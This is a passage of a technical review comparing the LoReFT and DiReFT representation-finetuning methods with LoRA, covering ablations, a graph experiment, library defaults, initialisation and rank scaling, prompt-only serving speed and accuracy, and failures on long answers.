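| Model | Difference term | Orthonormal rows | Unconstrained rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | kept | 42.6 (0.46), LoReFT | 42.4 (0.71) |
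| LLaMA-1 7B | removed | 42.9 (0.37) | 40.6 (0.44), DiReFT |
| LLaMA-1 13B | kept | 49.6 (0.71), LoReFT | 49.0 (0.63) |
| LLaMA-1 13B | removed | 49.3 (0.39) | 48.0 (1.23), DiReFT |

Removing either part alone made no clear difference. If the two effects added up, DiReFT, which removes both parts, would have scored 42.7 on the 7B model, about two points more than it did. This could mean that LoReFT needs at least one of the two parts but doesn't need both. On the 13B model, DiReFT also scored lower than the added effects would predict, but by only 0.7 points, and its scores varied more between runs.

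There is a confound, however. Every version except DiReFT ran with the settings that Wu, Arora and colleagues had chosen for LoReFT. DiReFT had its own:

| Setting | LoReFT and the single-removal versions | DiReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 8 | 16 |
| Layers edited | all 32 | 8 |
| Functions per layer | 1 | 2 |
| Batch size | 32 | 8 |
| Weight decay | none | 0.06 |

Training settings can easily change the score by two points. When Wu, Arora and colleagues trained LoReFT on the same benchmark for 3 passes through the data instead of 12, with half the batch size, its score on the 7B model fell from 42.6 to 39.3.

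Separate tuning should, if anything, have helped DiReFT, because its search also included the values chosen for LoReFT, but the search could well have missed better settings. The options allow about 1.4 million combinations, far too many to try, and the search used only 300 GSM8K problems to score the ones it tried. At an accuracy near 25%, such a score has a standard error of 2.5 points from chance alone. A run of DiReFT with LoReFT's settings would have completed the two-by-two design.

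The instruction-following experiment is the cleaner comparison because DiReFT and LoReFT used the same settings, and the gap between them was only 0.75 points. However, Wu, Arora and colleagues fixed the learning rate in advance, and that value may have suited one method better than the other. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues later changed DiReFT's initialisation and scaling and found it more effective than LoReFT.

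Two other versions in the ablation help explain why the difference term matters so little. Both drop Wh, so the edit no longer depends on the prompt through the trained matrix W. The version h + Rᵀb adds the same vector to every token it edits in a layer, and it scored 31.3 on the 7B model. Restoring the difference term, which gives h + Rᵀ(b − Rh), raised the score to 37.1. On the 13B model, the same change raised it from 39.5 to 47.4. The difference term therefore helps when nothing else can remove the old coordinates, but when Wh is present, W can learn to do the subtraction and the benefit disappears.

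### A comparison on graphs

LoReFT had a clearer lead in an experiment outside language. *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph (papers linked by citations, for example) using both their features and their connections. The test nodes came from a different distribution than the training nodes. The method froze the model's weights and edited the hidden representations of only the nodes with the least certain predictions.

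| Accuracy (%) | Cora | PubMed | CiteSeer | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 88.77 | 86.89 | 75.80 | 79.96 |
| DiReFT | 87.14 | 83.67 | 74.48 | 76.94 |
| DiReFT without the bias | 88.03 | 83.34 | 74.31 | 77.32 |

LoReFT scored 1.3 to 3.2 points higher than DiReFT. Tent, an older method that adapts some of the network's own parameters, also outperformed DiReFT on Cora, PubMed and WikiCS, scoring 87.21, 85.09 and 78.63 respectively.

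Zhang and colleagues credit the orthogonality constraint and the difference term. They say the constraint keeps representations from moving too far from what the network learned in pretraining. It cannot guarantee that, because W and b are unconstrained and can make the edit arbitrarily large. It may still make large edits less likely during training, which would matter more here than in the language experiments because these edits were trained without labels. The loss rewarded reconstructing hidden node features and making confident predictions, and an edit can improve both while making the classifications worse.

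The size of the gap is harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues tuned the rank, layers and learning rate of their LoReFT-based method for each dataset, but they report no separate tuning for DiReFT and no spread for these scores. DiReFT can match the version without a bias (last row) by setting b to zero, yet it scored 0.9 points lower on Cora, so differences of about a point can arise from training alone. Zhang and colleagues also describe DiReFT as needing less computation, but they timed only the LoReFT version.

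### DiReFT in software

*ReFT* came with pyreft, a Python library that works with pretrained language models from Hugging Face. The user chooses a layer, a rank and a model component, such as "block_output" for the residual stream after that layer. The user also chooses a class that contains the edit's formula, such as `LoreftIntervention` for LoReFT. The library then wraps the frozen model and trains only the edit. The introductory example on PyPI applies a single rank-4 LoReFT edit at layer 15, and only to the last token of the prompt.

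The Adapters library defines the methods with two settings. `orthogonality` controls the constraint on R, and `subtract_projection` controls the difference term. `LoReftConfig` keeps both, `NoReftConfig` drops only the constraint, and `DiReftConfig` drops both. No ready-made class drops only the difference term, but the two settings should produce that version too. This makes it easy to set up the run missing from the 2024 ablation by changing only these settings and keeping the rank, layers and positions fixed.

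However, the library's default `DiReftConfig()` makes a rank-1 edit in every layer to the first three tokens and none at the end, according to AdapterHub. This resembles the GLUE settings and makes sense for RoBERTa, where every token's vector draws on the whole text. In a Llama model, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. If prompts open with the same words, their first three vectors are the same, so DiReFT makes the same edit whatever the question is. To make the edit depend on the question, the user has to set `suffix_positions` above zero.

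## Initialisation, learning rate and choice of positions

In the 2024 experiments, DiReFT and LoReFT both started from random matrices, so they changed the model's output before any training. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues fixed this in 2026, added a scale factor that depends on the rank, and compared the two methods again. This time DiReFT did slightly better. They also tested editing representations only at prompt positions, which needs far fewer resources when serving many personalised models at once but lowers accuracy somewhat.

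### Starting from an edit of zero

LoRA sets B to zero before training, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. The first ReFT software instead started with a random edit. It made LoReFT's R a random matrix with orthonormal rows and left the other matrices at PyTorch's default, where every entry is a random number between −1/√d and 1/√d. Early training then went into recovering the performance lost to this edit.

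By a rough calculation, an untrained LoReFT moves h by about √(4r/3d) of its own length, because it deletes whatever h contained along r random directions and writes random values there. In Llama 3.2 1B, where d is 2,048, that is 2.6% at rank 1 and 14% at rank 32, in each of 16 layers. An untrained DiReFT deletes nothing and its W₂ has shorter rows, so it moves h by only about 4% at rank 32. LoReFT's larger initial edit at higher rank fits a finding by Lanpouthakoun and colleagues that raising the rank in the old LoReFT did not reliably lower the loss, which they also suspect was due to the random start.

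The proposed fix makes both methods start with an edit of zero. For DiReFT, it initially sets W₁ and b to zero and gives W₂ orthonormal rows, which need not stay orthonormal during training. For LoReFT, it initially sets W = R and b = 0, so the new coordinates equal the old ones.

### Why the scale should shrink with rank

The second change multiplies the edit by a constant s:

Φ(h) = h + s·W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), with s = 1/√r

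The factor 1/√r is meant to let the best learning rate for one rank also work for the others, which avoids a separate search at each rank. The argument for it is based on a single token and the first step of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its size. On the first step this leaves only the gradient's sign, so every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the learning rate η.

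W₂ does not change, because the r numbers it multiplies, W₁h + b, are all zero. Every entry of W₁ changes by η. Within each row, the changes either all have the same signs as the matching entries of h or all have the opposite signs. When the row multiplies h, the products therefore all have the same sign, and their sum has size η‖h‖₁, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of h's entries. The bias adds another η with the same sign, so each of the r numbers is now η(‖h‖₁ + 1) or its negative.

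A vector of r numbers of equal size is √r times as long as one of them. W₂ᵀ preserves its length, because the rows of W₂ are still orthonormal. After one step, the edit has length

sη(‖h‖₁ + 1)√r

With h = (1, 1, 1), η = 0.01 and s = 1, the edit has length 0.04 at rank 1 and 0.057 at rank 2. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 makes the edit four times as long if s stays fixed. Scaling s by 1/√r cuts it to a quarter at rank 16 and keeps the length the same.

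In a real batch, the gradients of many tokens combine, so the products no longer all add in the same direction. The typical size of each number still doesn't depend on r, so the factor √r should remain. The proof covers only DiReFT, but Lanpouthakoun and colleagues scale LoReFT the same way. As a side effect, LoReFT's edited coordinates become (1 − s)Rh + s(Wh + b), which has a built-in overwrite of the old value only at rank 1. At rank 16, three quarters of the old value remains, though W can learn to remove it.

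The paper's appendices are inconsistent about which DiReFT matrix starts at zero. The section on initialisation gives the version above, while the implementation notes make W₁ orthonormal and W₂ zero. The proof begins by setting W₂ to zero, but its equations work only if W₁ is zero. Both versions start with no edit, but they need different scales. If W₂ starts at zero, the first step gives all its rows the same direction, apart from sign, and the r contributions to the edit add up in proportion to r instead of √r, so the matching scale would be 1/r.

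To test the scaling, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 examples from Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset. They tried ranks from 1 to 32 and learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², and measured the loss on 500 other examples. The best learning rate varied with rank under the old set-up but was nearly the same at every rank under the new one, generally 10⁻³, but 3 × 10⁻⁴ for DiReFT on the 8B model. If W₂ had started at zero, the 1/√r scale should have shifted the best rate by a factor of about 5.7 between ranks 1 and 32. The search should have detected that shift, because neighbouring rates differed by a factor of only about three. The result therefore favours the version in which W₁ starts at zero.

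Too high a learning rate still does more harm at higher ranks. On the 8B model, a rate of 3 × 10⁻³ gave a loss of 0.647 at rank 1, only slightly above the best loss, but at rank 16 training broke down and the loss reached 11.8.

### DiReFT and LoReFT after the repair

The table shows each method's lowest loss on Llama 3.2 1B when the method edits every token, including generated tokens. OpenThoughts is a dataset of long reasoning examples.

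| Dataset and rank | DiReFT | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3, rank 1 | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| Tülu-3, rank 16 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
| OpenThoughts, rank 1 | 1.492 | 1.496 |
| OpenThoughts, rank 16 | 1.375 | 1.385 |

These gaps are very small. The largest, 0.010, corresponds to DiReFT giving the correct token a probability about 1% higher on average (for example, 50.5% instead of 50%). By comparison, doubling DiReFT's rank from 8 to 16 on OpenThoughts lowered its loss by 0.027. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance test for these gaps. The OpenThoughts scores at rank 16 also come from one run per method, at different learning rates.

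On Tülu-3, DiReFT had the lower loss at all six ranks from 1 to 32 when each method used its best learning rate. At the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁵, LoReFT had the lower loss (0.883 against 0.890 at rank 1). This may be because LoReFT's difference term lets the first step change R as well as W, so its edit grows faster. The choice of learning rate can therefore decide which method looks better, as it may have done in the 2024 instruction-following test.

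DiReFT and LoReFT differed more on GSM8K, the school math problems, after supervised training of Llama 3.1 8B with edits to the prompt only. Both scored about 50% at rank 4. From rank 8 to rank 64, DiReFT's best scores were 54.4% to 55.2% and LoReFT's were 50.4% to 51.1%. These scores are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 47.7% for prompt-only DiReFT at rank 8 after supervised training on the same task. LoReFT had done better on arithmetic in 2024.

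Per parameter, the repaired DiReFT looks roughly level with LoRA, or slightly behind. Rank-1 LoRA on all seven weight matrices in each layer trains about as many parameters as DiReFT would at rank 10 or 11. On Tülu-3 with the 1B model, LoRA's loss was 0.805, compared with DiReFT's 0.813 at rank 8 and 0.809 at rank 16. On OpenThoughts, LoRA's loss was 1.393, compared with DiReFT's 1.402 at rank 8 and 1.375 at rank 16.

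### Why prompt-only edits are faster to serve

A language model generates text in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores vectors for each token, called keys and values, that later tokens use. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Prefill is limited by computation, because a GPU can load the model's weights once and use them for many tokens. Decode is limited by memory traffic, because the GPU has to read all the weights at each step to produce just one token per request. Servers therefore decode many requests together, so that the GPU reads the weights once per step for the whole batch.

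Personal adapters (trained add-ons such as a LoRA or a set of DiReFT edits) weaken this economy. If 32 users in a batch have 32 different adapters, the GPU has to read each one for the sake of a single token. The first multiplication in LoRA or DiReFT performs about

1 / (1/r + 1/b + 1/d)

operations per byte it reads, where b is the number of tokens sharing the adapter. At rank 8 with one token, that is less than one. An H100 GPU needs about 295 to keep its processors busy.

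Lanpouthakoun and colleagues apply the adapter only during prefill and remove it before decoding. The adapter covers the whole prompt, whereas in 2024 it covered only the beginning and end. The approach works for both LoRA and DiReFT.

Prompt-only DiReFT and prompt-only LoRA both ran faster than ordinary LoRA in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. With 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, prompt-only DiReFT processed 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA, and prompt-only LoRA processed 1.87 times as many. Most of the gain on this model comes from the choice of positions, since changing LoRA's formula to DiReFT's adds almost nothing. The formula matters more in smaller models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 2.21 for DiReFT and 1.83 for LoRA, and on Qwen 2.5 0.5B they were 2.39 and 1.63.

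Memory traffic probably explains only part of the slowdown. A rank-1 LoRA for the 8B model takes about 5 megabytes, so 32 of them add 168 megabytes to the 16 gigabytes of weights that the GPU reads at each step. Even if vLLM padded each adapter to rank 8, the GPU would read only about 8% more. Yet with 32 adapters, ordinary LoRA ran at roughly half the speed of prompt-only DiReFT, which was nearly as fast as the model with no adapter. The rest of the slowdown may come from running many small operations at every step, since LoRA corrects seven matrices per layer and DiReFT makes one edit.

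The workload also suited the method. Half the prompts had fewer than about 17 tokens, while the answers averaged around 1,000, so an adapter applied only to the prompt ran on about 2% of the tokens. A service with long prompts and short answers would gain less.

### What prompt-only edits cost in accuracy

Prompt-only training raised the loss of both methods in every supervised setting. The table compares DiReFT at rank 16 with LoRA at rank 1.

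| Method | Tokens edited | Tülu-3, 1B | Tülu-3, 8B | OpenThoughts, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiReFT | all | 0.809 | 0.624 | 1.375 |
| DiReFT | prompt only | 0.824 | 0.638 | 1.483 |
| LoRA | all | 0.805 | 0.624 | 1.393 |
| LoRA | prompt only | 0.823 | 0.633 | 1.482 |

Intervening only on prompt tokens does the most harm on OpenThoughts, where the answers are long. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that a higher rank can compensate with almost no loss of speed. On Tülu-3 with the 8B model, prompt-only DiReFT needed rank 256 to reach a loss of 0.634, which DiReFT on all tokens reached at rank 2. On OpenThoughts, prompt-only LoRA at rank 64 still had a higher loss (1.426) than ordinary LoRA at rank 1.

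A higher loss does not necessarily mean worse answers, so they also trained the base versions of both Llama models on Tülu-3 and tested them on instruction-following, general knowledge and GSM8K. Over 16 pairs of prompt-only and all-token runs, the difference in average score was not statistically significant (p = 0.083), but this is only weak evidence that the two are equal. On the 8B model, editing all tokens scored higher in seven of the eight pairs, and by 1.5 points on average over all eight. When the 16 pairs were tested individually, nine differed significantly, and editing all tokens scored higher in eight of those. One prompt-only score is also in doubt, because the main table gives DiReFT 50.6 at rank 64 on the 8B model, while the detailed results for that run average about 3.

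In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the models wrote their own solutions to math and programming problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Prompt-only adapters scored significantly lower than ordinary ones, by an average of 2.04 points over 36 pairs (p = 0.014). They did worse in 10 of the 12 GSM8K pairs. In the biggest exception, prompt-only LoRA at rank 8 scored 8.8 points higher, but this depends on a score of 53.45 for ordinary LoRA, which another table gives as 73.31. With the second figure, prompt-only LoRA scores 11 points lower and the average gap grows to about 2.6 points.

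Lanpouthakoun and colleagues describe prompt-only and all-token adapters as performing nearly equally on MATH, a harder set of math problems. For the 8B model, this is weak evidence about the choice of positions, because reinforcement learning mostly failed in both conditions. The untrained model scored 17.1, and all six prompt-only adapters and four of the six all-token adapters scored below that.

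### Long answers

If an adapter doesn't edit the hidden representations of later tokens, its effect might fade as the answer grows. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write long texts, then giving it 120 writing prompts, each with a requested length. An answer of the requested length scores 100, one twice that length scores 67, and one four times that length scores 0.

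Prompt-only LoRA followed the requested lengths about as well as ordinary LoRA, and its effect showed no sign of fading. Prompt-only DiReFT wrote far too much. On most requests for 2,000 words or more, it ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens, and on long requests its quality fell below that of the untrained model. DiReFT on all tokens improved length-following and maintained quality, so the failure came from combining DiReFT with prompt-only editing.

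LoRA did not fail in the same way as DiReFT when it was applied only to the MLP layers. This counts against the first explanation tested, which was that LoRA can change the matrices that produce the keys and values that generated tokens attend to, while DiReFT can influence those keys and values only through the residual stream.

The second possible explanation was that DiReFT at rank 16 has too few parameters. Raising the rank to 128 gave it about 34 million, more than the 28 million of the rank-16 LoRA that had succeeded on the MLP layers alone. The model still wrote at least 7,000 words on average whatever length the prompt requested, and it hit the limit on more than 70% of the requests for 2,000 words or more.

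Their remaining conjecture is that LoRA changes how the model encodes the prompt, whereas DiReFT adds a fixed signal that cannot carry the requested length. DiReFT's formula does not require the signal to be fixed, because only the bias term, s·W₂ᵀb, is constant. The other term, s·W₂ᵀW₁h, depends on the token's representation, which can differ between a request for 500 words and one for 5,000. LoRA's correction is also additive, but LoRA can act inside an MLP layer, before the non-linear step, where a small change may switch a neuron on for some inputs but not others.

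Training could still produce a nearly constant edit, if W₁h is almost the same for every prompt. Replacing each trained edit with its average over many prompts would test this. If the model then writes the same runaway answers, DiReFT has in effect learned a constant edit that makes the model write at length. If the answers change, the edit does carry information about the prompt, and the failure must arise in how the later layers use it. Training LoRA on only the output matrix of each MLP would test the other half of the conjecture, because that correction is added directly to the residual stream, as DiReFT's is.
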